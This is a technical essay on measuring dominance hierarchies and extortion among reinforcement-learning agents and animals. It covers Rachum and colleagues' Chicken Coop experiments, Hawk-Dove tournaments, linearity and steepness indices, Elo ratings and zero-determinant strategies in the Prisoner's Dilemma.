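If there are no fights and no rounds of mutual yielding, an agent passes the threshold of 0.55 when it gets its way in more than 77.5 per cent of rounds. Nothing in the game of Chicken requires this threshold, and researchers who study animals have used other thresholds, and sometimes other kinds of criteria.

*Predators Exacerbate Competitive Interactions and Dominance Hierarchies between Two Coral Reef Fishes* classed a fish as dominant if it started more than 90 per cent of the chases and nips between two competitors and the other fish retreated from or avoided it. Players in Chicken move simultaneously, so neither starts a fight, but we can apply the rule loosely to the share of a pair's hawk moves that came from i. That share is 71 per cent (1.0/1.4) in the fighting pair from the table and 100 per cent in the peaceful pair. Only the peaceful pair would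 pass the 90 per cent threshold, although both pairs have the same rapport.

Another approach is to test whether the imbalance could be due to chance. *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species* applies a binomial test to each of 270 pairs of species and finds a significant imbalance in 83 per cent of them, including every pair with more than 52 recorded interactions.

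This suits field biologists, who have few observations and need to know whether they can trust them. It suits simulations less well, because researchers can run as many rounds as they like. If i gets its way in 52 per cent of 10,000 rounds and j in 48 per cent, the difference is four standard deviations from zero, but the rapport is only 0.04, which few people would call dominance. The bird researchers also measured the size of the imbalance, and in 80 per cent of species pairs the dominant species won at least 80 per cent of contests. If every contest has a winner, that corresponds to a rapport of at least 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.55 is at least in a range that biologists would recognise.

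Repeating the analysis with a lower and a higher threshold, such as 0.3 and 0.8, is a simple safeguard. Pairs with a rapport close to 1 will pass every threshold, so a conclusion that depends on the exact threshold must come from the pairs in between.

### Agents that cannot tell whom they face

An agent can dominate one opponent and yield to another only if it knows which one it is facing. Rachum and colleagues tested how much this matters by sometimes replacing the number that identifies an agent's opponent with a random one. They varied the accuracy of this number from 0 (always random) to 1 (never replaced) in steps of 0.1, and trained ten populations of six agents at each level. The commands in their published code, *Chicken Coop*, match this description.

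Rapport rose as agents identified their opponents more accurately. The researchers set this accuracy themselves instead of comparing agents that happened to differ in it, so they could conclude that the ability to identify opponents was a cause of the higher rapport.

However, part of the rise follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose A has learned to press whenever it sees B's number, and B has learned to yield whenever it sees A's. Suppose also that each presses half the time when the number is random. At accuracy q, A presses B with probability q + (1 − q)/2, and B presses A with probability (1 − q)/2. The difference is q, so rapport would rise in step with accuracy even if the agents had learned the same responses at every level. To find out whether noise also prevents agents from learning those responses, researchers could train them with noisy numbers and then test them with accurate ones.

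Agents can also form lopsided pairs without recognising one another. An agent with no information about its opponent must treat all five opponents alike. With the payoffs of Rachum and colleagues, a group is in equilibrium when two agents always press (hawks) and four always yield (doves). Each hawk meets the other in a fifth of its rounds, so pressing earns it 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2, compared with −0.4 from yielding. Each dove meets a hawk in two fifths of its rounds, so pressing would earn it −1, compared with −0.8 from yielding. The eight hawk-dove pairs, out of fifteen pairs in total, would have a rapport of 1, and the average over all pairs would be 0.53. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* describes similar stable outcomes in groups of more than two, where players polarise into different ways of behaving.

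Such a group cannot have a dominance relationship in every pair. For A to dominate B and B to dominate C, A's aggressiveness would have to exceed C's by more than 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1, and aggressiveness cannot exceed 1. An agent in the middle of a rank order has to press some opponents and yield to others, which it can do only if it can tell them apart. The game itself therefore supports Rachum and colleagues' conclusion for complete hierarchies, but not for lopsided pairs in general.

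Animals also differ in how far they tell opponents apart. *Game theory in biology* describes winner and loser effects, in which a win makes an animal more likely to beat opponents it has never met, and a loss makes it less likely to. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* includes these effects in a model of animals that learn from reward. Each simulated animal has an inherited trait that sets how strongly it applies what it has learned about one opponent to the others. An animal at one extreme of such a trait would be in the same position as an agent with an accuracy of zero.

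### When dominance is stable and when sharing is

Rachum and colleagues' agents all start equal, so which of two agents will press depends on chance. The same was true in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, where two agents had to cross each other's path on a grid. The agent that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight ahead, and the other learned to wait or go around the first agent.

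Hall and colleagues studied what happens when one party is stronger. In their version of Hawk-Dove, a resource is worth 1. Two doves share it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, A wins with probability p. The winner gets the resource but pays a cost of c_W, and the loser gets nothing and pays c_L. A's expected payoff from a fight is therefore

p(1 − c_W) − (1 − p)c_L.

The researchers ran a tournament of sixteen strategies, seven of which used knowledge of p. Each pair played 10,000 contests of 1,000 rounds. They then looked for strategies that were evolutionarily stable, meaning that when everyone uses one, a rare newcomer with a different strategy can't do better. They kept the cost of winning at 0.1 and tried three costs of losing.

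Only one strategy was stable on its own at all three costs. An animal with this strategy plays tit for tat when the stage game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for both animals. It also plays tit for tat when it is the weaker animal, it would rather fight back than yield, and its opponent would rather fight than share. In every other case, it plays the equilibrium action, and if there is more than one equilibrium, the stronger animal presses and the weaker one yields. How two animals with this strategy treat each other depends on how often the stronger one wins fights.

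| Cost of losing | They share | They fight constantly | One dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | stronger wins 50–64% | stronger wins 64–82% | stronger wins over 82% |
| 0.6 | stronger wins 50–60% | never | stronger wins over 60% |
| 1.2 | never | never | any difference in strength |

The row for a cost of 0.2 shows how this works. If A wins 55 per cent of fights, it expects 0.41 from fighting, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from sharing. B expects 0.30 from fighting, which is more than the 0 it would get by yielding. B will therefore fight back if A presses, so A prefers to share, and they do. If A wins 70 per cent, it expects 0.57 from fighting and prefers that to sharing. B still expects 0.13, so it won't yield, and they fight in every round after the first. If A wins 90 per cent, B expects −0.09 from fighting, so it yields.

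Every value of p is equally likely in these tournaments, so the thresholds imply that dominance appears in about 36 per cent of pairs when the penalty for losing is lowest, 80 per cent at the middle penalty, and all pairs at the highest. Hall and colleagues conclude that sharing is stable only when fights carry a small penalty and the animals are about equally strong, and that this explains why dominance hierarchies are so widespread.

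Their results include an exception, though. At the highest cost of losing, a population in which 87 per cent of animals played Pavlov and 13 per cent played a modified version was also stable. If pairs formed at random in that population, about three quarters would consist of two Pavlov players, who share in nearly every round. A high cost of losing can therefore sustain a good deal of sharing if the animals ignore differences in strength.

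In this model, rapport can also fail to reflect unequal payoffs. When A wins 70 per cent of constant fights at the lowest cost, both animals press in all but the first round, so their rapport is almost zero, but A earns more than four times as much as B. Fights don't affect the payoff gap in Chicken because they cost both agents the same, but they do when fights have winners. For games like this one, a researcher would also need to record who won each fight.

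Real animals rarely know in advance how strong an opponent is. Hall and colleagues therefore ran further tournaments in which animals learned p, their chance of winning, by fighting. An animal using one of these learning strategies estimates p from its record so far, and some animals start with optimistic estimates, as though they had already won several fights.

An animal that begins as if it had won four fights, with a cost of losing of 0.6, estimates its chance of winning at 5/6. It presses as long as the estimate is at least 0.6. If it loses every fight, it switches to tit for tat after three losses, when the estimate has fallen to 5/9, and to always yielding after seven, when the estimate reaches 5/13. Without the initial optimism, its estimate would begin at 1/2 and it would play tit for tat from the start, so two such animals would share forever and never find out which was stronger.

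The least optimistic of these strategies did worse than most of the others, and the most aggressive ones did poorly when the penalty for losing was large. Animals using the most successful strategies fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. The fighting lasted longer when the two animals were close in strength.

The rapport measured in a pair like this depends on the length of the record. Suppose the optimistic animal loses its first seven fights to an opponent that always presses, then yields in every later round. Over 20 rounds, the rapport is 13/20 = 0.65. Over 1,000 rounds, it is 0.99. Measuring rapport in successive blocks of rounds, alongside the share of fights, would show a short contest followed by a settled relationship.

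These results are about which of sixteen strategies, chosen by Hall and colleagues, survive in a population. They don't show that agents trained by reward will find the same strategies. The payoff comparisons behind the table apply to any agent that plays this game, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that can't respond to the last move can't play the tit for tat that sharing depends on.

### Dominance and harm

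Whether high rapport leaves the subordinate worse off depends on what the pair would do otherwise. In the game of Hall and colleagues, a dominant animal gets 1 per round and its subordinate gets 0, while sharing gives each of them 0.5. The total is the same, so dominance changes who gets the resource but wastes none of it. Constant fighting wastes c_W + c_L in every round. If losing costs 1.2 and A wins 70 per cent of fights, B would average −0.57 per round from fighting, so it is better off yielding and getting 0.

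For the same reason, animals can be worse off on average when losing a fight does less harm. With the stable strategy, the average total payoff was 99.3 when losing a fight reduced an animal's payoff by 0.6 or 1.2, because the animals either shared or settled who would yield. The average was 87.5 when the reduction was 0.2, because many pairs then fought constantly.

In the Chicken game of Rachum and colleagues, a subordinate that always yields gets −2 per round, which is 8 points more than it would get from constant fighting but 3.5 points less than from taking turns. Rapport is zero in both alternatives, so a rise in rapport from 0 to 1 could be a large improvement or a substantial loss for the subordinate.

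## Rank orders in groups

Pairwise dominance relationships in a group may or may not form a rank order. To find out, researchers draw a graph with a point for each agent and an arrow from the dominant agent to the subordinate in each relationship. If every pair of agents has a relationship, mathematicians call the graph a tournament, because it has the same form as the results of a contest in which everyone plays everyone else and no game ends in a tie.

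The hierarchy is linear if we can line the agents up so that each agent dominates every agent after it. A cycle makes this impossible. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, none of the three can be placed ahead of the other two. Every tournament that isn't linear contains at least one cycle of three agents, so we can test for linearity by checking each group of three, or triad.

A shortcut is to count how many others each agent dominates. In a linear group of six, the counts are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, while a cycle produces ties. One population in Rachum and colleagues' study had an agent at the top, three in a cycle below it, and two more at the bottom, so its counts were 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The number of cyclic triads is the number of all triads minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over the agents, where s is an agent's count. Here that is 20 − (10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0) = 1.

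An agent's overall aggressiveness follows this count, so the cycle puts three agents at about 0.6 and none at 0.8 or 0.4. This fits Rachum and colleagues' observation that in some populations several agents converged on one level and left others empty.

### Three hundred populations

Rachum and colleagues call their group version of Chicken "Chicken Coop". In each episode, the agents play one round in random pairs. Every agent has its own neural network, trained with PPO on games within its own population only. The researchers trained 300 populations of six agents, and all of them settled into a dominance hierarchy.

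The populations formed 248 distinct hierarchies. Most appeared in only one population each, and the most common appeared in three. Only 17 contained cycles.

Six agents form 15 pairs, and the arrow between each pair can point either way, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 graphs. Six agents can be ranked in 6! = 720 ways, so only 2.2 per cent of the graphs are linear. If independent coin tosses set the direction of each arrow, about 7 of the 300 populations would be linear by chance.

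Between 249 and 283 populations had linear hierarchies, far more than expected by chance. The exact number is uncertain because Rachum and colleagues counted cycles among distinct hierarchies, and each cyclic hierarchy could have appeared in up to three populations. It is probably close to 283, since so many cyclic graphs are possible that repeats should be rare.

Who ended up where, by contrast, looks arbitrary. If 283 populations each drew one of the 720 orders with equal probability, the expected number of distinct orders would be

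720 × [1 − (719/720)²⁸³] ≈ 234.

The populations produced 231. (The cruder calculation, with 300 draws and no cycles, gives about 245, against 248 hierarchies in all.)

This test is not very sensitive, though. If one agent number had ranked first in half of the populations, we would expect about 209 distinct orders, and the shortfall would be obvious. If it had ranked first in 30 per cent of them, rather than the one sixth expected by chance, we would expect about 230, which we can't rule out from the data. Counting how often each agent number took each rank would be a better check for small biases.

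### Where the linearity comes from

The coin-toss comparison treats the 15 pairs as independent, but in these populations they are not. Each agent uses one network against all five opponents, so an update that makes it more likely to play hawk against one can also make it more likely to play hawk against the others. An agent that succeeds with hawk early on may then play it more often against everyone. If agents come to differ in their general tendency to play hawk, the more hawkish agent in each pair will tend to dominate.

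The network may produce something like the winner and loser effects seen in animals. A simple test would be to give each agent a separate stored estimate for every opponent, so that nothing carries over from one opponent to another. Each pair would then be playing its own two-player game, and the share of populations with a linear rank order should fall to around 2 per cent.

Olof Leimar built this kind of carry-over into a model explicitly in *The evolution of social dominance through reinforcement learning* (2021). Leimar and Bshary (2022) extended the model in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*. Individual i's preference for the aggressive action against j is

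l = fθᵢ + (1 − f)θᵢⱼ + γξ,

and the probability of acting aggressively is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Here θᵢ is what i has learned from its contests in general, θᵢⱼ is what it has learned about j in particular, and ξ is a noisy observation of which of the two is stronger, which γ weights. The trait f sets how far learning carries over between opponents, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1.

The individuals learn by an actor-critic method, in which one set of numbers determines their actions and another estimates the expected reward. They inherit f and their learning rates, and these traits evolve by selection over thousands of generations. Chicken Coop includes learning within a lifetime but no selection between generations.

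Leimar and Bshary report that very strong winner and loser effects in the 2021 model made hierarchies form more slowly or, in extreme cases, not at all, particularly in large groups. The same should hold in Chicken Coop. Some carry-over would help a linear order form, but complete carry-over would prevent it, because agents in the middle have to treat opponents ranked above them differently from those ranked below.

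Fighting also has to cost something. When Leimar and Bshary removed all costs from their model, individuals kept fighting and no hierarchies formed.

The PPO agents formed hierarchies even though they did not differ in fighting ability. *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* also reports hierarchies among equally strong competitors, in a simulation where the results of earlier contests affect later ones. In *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, Chase and Lindquist (2016) examined hens and cichlid fish and found serious deficiencies in the standard explanation that hierarchies come from differences between individuals. A high rank in Chicken Coop is therefore no evidence that an agent is a better learner.

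### Passing a hierarchy on

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of the agents that formed it. They trained ten populations of six agents, moved between zero and four agents from each into a new population, and filled the remaining places with untrained newcomers. They made 30 new populations for each original population and each number of agents moved, then trained the newcomers at ten times the original learning rate.

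To compare the old hierarchy with the new one, they needed a distance. In their text they define it as the share of relationships that point the same way in both hierarchies, but their formula is

distance = 1 − (relationships that point the same way) / (all pairs).

The two definitions are opposites, so two identical hierarchies have a distance of 1 under the wording and 0 under the formula. The formula must be the intended one, because the researchers subtract the distance from 1 to get what they call transmission fidelity. They calculate fidelity only from pairs of newcomers, so it is the share of those pairs in which the same agent number dominates as in the original population.

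With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median fidelity was 80 per cent. Four newcomers form only six pairs, so a single group can score 67 or 83 per cent but not 80, and the reported median is presumably five pairs out of six. We would expect three by chance. Two unrelated rank orders of four agents agree on five or more pairs one time in six, so one such group would mean little, but a median at that level over 300 groups is much less likely to arise by chance.

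An experienced agent plays hawk against the agent numbers it used to dominate and dove against the rest. Two experienced agents therefore sort the newcomers into at most three bands: above both, between them, and below both. Their play gives almost no information about the order within a band.

Averaged over all the places that two agents can occupy in a line of six, half of the newcomer pairs fall into different bands. If the newcomers got all of these pairs right and settled the others by chance, the mean fidelity would be 75 per cent and the median group would match on five pairs out of six, which is what the researchers found.

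Rounds between two newcomers are also relevant to where linearity comes from. No experienced agent takes part in them, so they don't directly train either newcomer on who should yield. But a newcomer from the top band has learned to press both experienced agents, and one from the bottom band has learned to yield to both, because an agent loses 10 points when it presses an opponent that presses back. The newcomers can form the correct order only if these habits carry over to other opponents.

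### Hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 flocks of four white Leghorn hens, which other researchers had observed for two days. For both agents and hens, they averaged the aggressiveness of all individuals that held the same rank in their groups. Average aggressiveness fell steadily from the top rank to the bottom in both.

I don't think this resemblance means much, because ranking random numbers also produces an even slope. If six agents each have a random aggressiveness between 0 and 1 and we rank them by it, the averages by rank over many groups will be 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29 and 0.14, even though the agents have no relationships with each other.

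The link is even tighter in Chicken Coop, where this graph includes only linear populations, so the averages have to approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. For hens, the slope is expected but not quite guaranteed, since a dominant hen might seldom need to peck. A better comparison would rank individuals on the first half of the record and plot their aggressiveness in the second.

Rachum and colleagues compared cycles in 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed for 22 days, with cycles in 30 populations of 12 agents. They computed each rank's "rank linearity", the probability that a single individual holds that rank instead of sharing it with others in a cycle. In the population described above, with three agents in a cycle, ranks 1, 5 and 6 are linear and ranks 2, 3 and 4 are not. In both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the most likely to be linear.

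There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers chose the learning rate for these runs, 15 times the usual one, to make the agents resemble the mice as closely as possible. Second, even if cycles of three fell at random, they would involve the top and bottom ranks a third as often as the middle ones. A cycle takes up three neighbouring ranks, and a line of 12 has ten places for such a block. The top and bottom ranks each belong to only one of these places, while every rank from the third to the tenth belongs to three.

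### Indices for linearity

Animal researchers have developed several indices of hierarchy, and most would work on learning agents with little change. Suppose that, among four agents, every pair has met except A and D. We count a win when one agent presses and the other yields, and leave out fights and rounds in which both yield. Each row shows an agent's wins over the others.

| Wins over… | A | B | C | D |
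|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 9 | never met |
| **B** | 2 | – | 7 | 9 |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | – | 6 |
| **D** | never met | 1 | 4 | – |

Landau's h uses only the direction of each relationship. If Vᵢ is the number of agents that agent i dominates and n is the size of the group, then

h = 12/(n³ − n) × Σ [Vᵢ − (n − 1)/2]².

Landau's h is 1 for a linear hierarchy and 0 when every agent dominates equally many others. The pair A and D is missing, so we don't know which of them to credit. One old solution adds 0.5 to each one's count of agents dominated. The four counts are then 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 2.5, so h = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

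De Vries (1995) showed in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* that this treatment makes the index systematically too low. His correction fills in each unknown relationship at random many times and averages the results. In our table, h would be 1 if A dominated D and 0.2 if D dominated A, so the corrected value is 0.6.

A linearity score of 0.6 is exactly the average for four agents whose arrows point at random. (For n agents, the average is 3/(n + 1).) Small groups can't provide much evidence of linearity, because 37.5 per cent of four-agent graphs and 11.7 per cent of five-agent graphs are linear by chance alone. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single flock of four hens.

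*socialh*, a software package for analysing animal hierarchies, treats an h above 0.9 as generally indicating a strongly linear hierarchy. A single cyclic triad among six agents lowers h to 0.89, so a group of that size passes only if its hierarchy is perfectly linear, whereas a group of 12 can contain up to seven cyclic triads and still pass.

De Vries's correction is for relationships that exist but that nobody has observed. In simulations, a pair may have met hundreds of times and still have no dominance relationship. In the earlier group of two agents that always press and four that always yield, 7 of the 15 pairs have no relationship. If we treat those pairs as unknown and fill them in at random, the average h is 0.89, the same as for a complete hierarchy with one cycle. If we give each agent in those pairs half, h is 0.69. Neither number shows that almost half of the pairs have no relationship,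 so researchers should report that share separately.

Triangle transitivity, introduced in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2012), uses only complete triads, those in which all three pairs have a relationship, so it doesn't require filling in missing relationships. P is the share of these triads that are free of cycles. Six of the eight ways to draw the arrows in a triad are free of cycles, so P is 0.75 by chance. The index, 4(P − 0.75), is therefore 0 for random arrows and 1 for perfect transitivity. In our table the complete triads are ABC and BCD. Both are transitive, so the index is 1, though it uses only two of the four triads. The group of two hawks and four doves has no complete triads, so its index is undefined.

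*Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* notes that triangle transitivity can be more accurate than the corrected h when there are few observations. Triangle transitivity loses this advantage in Chicken Coop, where every pair meets about 100 times per generation.

*The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2015) compares each of 172 animal groups from 113 studies with a baseline of 1,000 randomised versions, which keep the pattern of who met whom but randomise which animal in each pair was dominant. Cycles were rarer than in the randomised versions in 99 per cent of the groups. Learning agents that form few cycles therefore resemble nearly all of these groups, so we can't use that result to tell whether the agents are more like hens or elephants.

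The researchers counted an animal as dominant over another if it won more than half of their contests. With learning agents, that rule would produce an arrow between nearly every pair, even if the agents acted at random. A higher threshold, such as the 0.55 used by Rachum and colleagues, prevents this but leaves more pairs without an arrow.

### Scores and steepness

David's score uses the proportion of contests that each agent won, and gives more credit for beating successful opponents. Let w be the sum of an agent's win proportions, and w₂ the same sum with each proportion multiplied by the beaten opponent's own w. Define l and l₂ in the same way for losses. Then

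David's score = w + w₂ − l − l₂.

For A, w is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and w₂ is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.34. Its losses give l = 0.3 and l₂ = 0.44, so its score is 3.3. The scores of B, C and D are 1.1, −1.7 and −2.7. The weighting matters here. On w alone, B would come first with 1.8, only because it met one more opponent than A.

When every pair has met, the formula reduces to nw − n(n − 1)/2, so the weighting does not change the order given by w. For Chicken Coop, David's score therefore ranks agents in the same order as their summed win proportions.

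Steepness measures how large the differences between ranks are. To compute it, researchers add n(n − 1)/2 to each David's score, divide by n, and take the slope of the best-fitting line through the results in rank order. The maximum of 1 means that the higher-ranked agent wins every contest. If the higher-ranked agent in every pair wins six contests in ten, steepness is 0.2, although the hierarchy is perfectly linear and h is 1. Steepness in this example equals the rapport of each pair, provided that no round ends in a fight or with both agents yielding.

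Steepness in our table is 0.52, but it would be 0.74 if A had met D and won all ten contests. *The socio-matrix reloaded*, a study of wild lemurs, discusses how missing pairs lower steepness and points out that this is misleading when the pairs did interact but observers missed it. In *Reducing the bias due to unknown relationships in measuring the steepness*, Saccà, Gort and colleagues propose a way to reduce this effect.

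### Elo ratings and changing ranks

Elo ratings come from chess. Each agent has a rating R, and before a contest the expected chance that i beats j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

If i wins, its rating rises by k(1 − E) and j's falls by the same amount, where k is a constant the researcher chooses. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

Unlike the other indices, Elo depends on the order of events. Let A and B start at 1,000 with k = 100. If A wins twice and then loses, it finishes 26 points ahead. If A loses first and then wins twice, it finishes 120 points ahead, with the same record of two wins and one loss. This sensitivity to order is useful if A has overtaken B, but it adds noise if nothing has changed between them.

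For animals with a stable hierarchy, *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* shuffles the order of the contests 1,000 times and averages the ratings. The agents of Rachum and colleagues have fixed policies within each generation, so the order of rounds within a generation doesn't matter, but the order of generations does. A researcher could shuffle the rounds within each generation and keep the generations in sequence.

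Elo handles missing pairs by comparing agents through shared opponents, which would place A above D in our table. This works only if the hierarchy is already roughly linear. Three agents in a perfect cycle have about the same rating, and so do three agents with no relationships. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* notes that Elo has no formal test of linearity, so we have to check linearity from the arrows.

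| Index | What it needs | Pairs that never met | Changes of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's h | direction of each relationship | half each, or random filling | hidden in pooled data |
| Triangle transitivity | direction of each relationship | skips their triads | hidden in pooled data |
| David's score | win proportions | contribute nothing | hidden in pooled data |
| Steepness | win proportions | usually lower it | hidden in pooled data |
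| Elo rating | contests in order | infers them from shared opponents | follows them, with a lag |

Studies of learning agents have rarely used these indices. An exception is Leimar and Bshary, who ranked individuals in groups of eight using a method from Landau based on how many others each dominates, and computed Elo ratings for comparison. The average correlation between the two was 0.90 to 0.95. Since both come from the same contests, this mainly shows that the methods agree.

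Their correlation between rank and fighting ability is more informative, because the researchers assigned ability before any contests. It was mostly 0.85 to 0.89, but fell to 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top-ranked individual gained from its rank. Chicken Coop has no measure of ability that is independent of the contests. The nearest substitute would be to check whether ranks from some generations predict who yields in others.

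That check would also reveal instability, which Rachum and colleagues saw in preliminary experiments with higher learning rates. Agents settled firmly into a rank for some generations, then settled into another. Pooling results across such changes can create a false cycle. Suppose the order is A, B, C in the first third of a run, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the last. Over the whole run, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, so the group is cyclic by majority rule even though it was linear at every moment.

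## Extortion measured from payoffs and play

The measures so far are based on agents' actions. We can also measure the payoff gap, which is how much more one agent earns than another. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't show how the leading agent got ahead.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in Chicken, the payoff gap between the two players is proportional to the difference in their aggressiveness. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gap per round is five times that difference.

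Luck, an opponent's mistakes and skill can each produce a gap between two agents' payoffs. If both agents choose by tossing coins for 100 rounds, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of 35 points. An agent that always defects beats a coin-tosser by an average of 2.5 points a round without influencing its choices. A skilled agent can also open a gap by working out that its opponent cooperates regardless and defecting every time.

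An extorting agent responds to its opponent's moves so that the opponent earns the most by cooperating, but the extorting agent takes the larger share of the gains from that cooperation.

### How one player can fix the ratio

Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

A player with a memory-one strategy cooperates with probability p₁ if both players cooperated in the previous round, p₂ if only it did, p₃ if only the other player did, and p₄ if neither did. The expected changes in its cooperation from one round to the next are p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄. The first two subtract 1 because the player has just cooperated in those cases.

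Over a long game, the changes in a player's rate of cooperation must average to zero against any opponent, because the rate can't keep rising or falling forever.

Now suppose the player picks its probabilities so that, after every outcome, the change equals

α × (own payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ,

with the same α, β and γ each time. The changes average zero, so this combination of payoffs must average zero as well. If s is the player's long-run average payoff and s′ the opponent's, then αs + βs′ + γ = 0. Strategies that achieve this are called zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix algebra in Press and Dyson's proof.

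Extortion is the case where γ = −P(α + β). The equation then becomes

s − P = χ(s′ − P), with χ = −β/α.

Each side of this equation contains a player's surplus, the amount that player earns above the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is the ratio of the two surpluses, and the strategy is extortionate when χ is above 1.

### Extort-2

The standard example is Extort-2, with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). Its coefficients are α = 1/18 and β = −1/9, so its extortion factor is 2. The table shows a check of these coefficients against each outcome.

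| Last round | Change in cooperation | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | α × own + β × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −1/9 | 2 | 2 | 1/9 − 2/9 = −1/9 |
| It cooperated, the other defected | −1/2 | −1 | 4 | −1/18 − 4/9 = −1/2 |
| It defected, the other cooperated | 1/3 | 4 | −1 | 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, only the first and third outcomes can occur. If x is the share of rounds in which Extort-2 cooperates, then x = (8/9)x + (1/3)(1 − x), which gives x = 3/4. It earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 a round, and its opponent earns 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The surpluses are 2.5 and 1.25.

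This agent would seem mild if judged by how often it defects. Its aggressiveness is 0.25, half that of an agent that chooses each move by coin toss. The pair's rapport is also 0.25, far below the 0.55 that Rachum and colleagues require for dominance.

The scores from this match wouldn't be enough to identify extortion either. An agent that ignores its opponent and defects at random in a quarter of rounds would also earn 3.5 a round to its opponent's 2.25. The two agents' scores would differ only if the opponent changed its play. If the opponent starts to defect every time, the random agent earns 0.25 a round and the opponent earns 4. Extort-2 soon stops cooperating with such an opponent, and both then earn 1.

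| Opponent | Extort-2 earns | Opponent earns | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Alternates between cooperating and defecting | 2.54 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap in scores varies with the opponent, but the ratio of surpluses is 2 whenever there is a surplus. In the long run, tit for tat forces equal scores, and Extort-2's ratio allows equal scores only when both are 1.

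### Detecting extortion in a record of play

Researchers who observe an agent usually don't know the probabilities with which it chooses its moves. Vincent Knight and colleagues give a method for recognising extortion from the moves alone in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They illustrate it with 20 rounds between Extort-2 and an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

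The first step is to estimate the four probabilities by counting. In that record, Extort-2 cooperated after 2 of 2 rounds of mutual cooperation, after 1 of the 5 rounds in which only its opponent defected, after 3 of the 8 in which only it defected, and after none of the 4 mutual defections. These counts give the estimate (1, 0.2, 0.375, 0). If an outcome never occurred, the researchers use the agent's overall rate of cooperation as the probability that it cooperates after that outcome.

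The next step is to compare the estimate with the strategies that are exactly extortionate. With the usual payoffs, these satisfy three conditions:

p₄ = 0, p₁ = [2(p₂ + p₃) + 1]/3, and p₂ + p₃ < 1.

The last condition means that after a round in which the players chose differently, the agent cooperates less than half the time on average. The estimate above fails the second condition, which requires p₁ to be 0.72. An exact test would therefore fail to identify a strategy we know is extortionate.

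So Knight and colleagues look for the nearest fit. They choose the α and β that come closest to reproducing the four changes in cooperation, as in ordinary linear regression. Call the changes d₁ to d₄, and let u = 2d₁ − d₂ + 4d₃ and v = 2d₁ + 4d₂ − d₃. With the usual payoffs, the solution is

α = (21u + 4v)/425 and β = (4u + 21v)/425.

In the example, the changes are 0, −0.8, 0.375 and 0, so u = 2.3 and v = −3.575. This gives α = 0.08 and β = −0.155, so the estimated factor is 1.94, close to the true value of 2. The squares of the remaining errors sum to 0.04.

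We need both numbers, as the values for some familiar strategies show. These follow directly from the strategies' definitions.

| Strategy | Factor χ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always defect | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| Cooperate at random in 75% of rounds | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Always cooperate | 0.06 | 1.24 |
| Pavlov | 16.00 | 1.24 |

A strategy's play suggests extortion only when the factor is above 1 and the error is small. Knight and colleagues leave open how small the error has to be. Always defecting doesn't qualify because its factor is negative, even though its error is small. Pavlov has a very large factor, but its error is too large for the factor to be meaningful.

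In tests on matches of 2,000 rounds, repeated 60 times, the method measured factors within 0.03 of the true values for strategies with factors of 2, 3, 4 and 10, with errors of practically zero.

An agent that ignores the last round can't pass this test. Its four probabilities are equal, so p₄ = 0 would make them all zero, which violates the condition on p₁. Rachum and colleagues' agents can't see their opponent's last move, so they can't extort in this sense, however high their rapport.

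### Where the method fails

Short records are the most obvious difficulty. An estimate of p₂ from five rounds has a standard error of about 0.2. Reducing this to 0.05 takes 100 visits to the same outcome, or about 430 rounds against the alternating opponent. Knight and colleagues found that the number of rounds needed varied with the pair. Ten rounds were enough to show that one of their best-scoring strategies was not zero-determinant, but some strategies took much longer to classify.

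A longer record doesn't help if some outcomes never occur. When Extort-2 plays an unconditional cooperator, its opponent never defects, so p₂ and p₄ have to be filled in. (The paper mistakenly names p₃ and p₄.) Using Extort-2's overall cooperation rate of 75 per cent gives a factor of 1.22 and an error of 0.58, which is weak evidence of extortion. Using 50 per cent instead gives a factor of 2.00 and an error of 0.25. The method is therefore weakest where extortion earns the most, because the result depends partly on a guess about the missing values.

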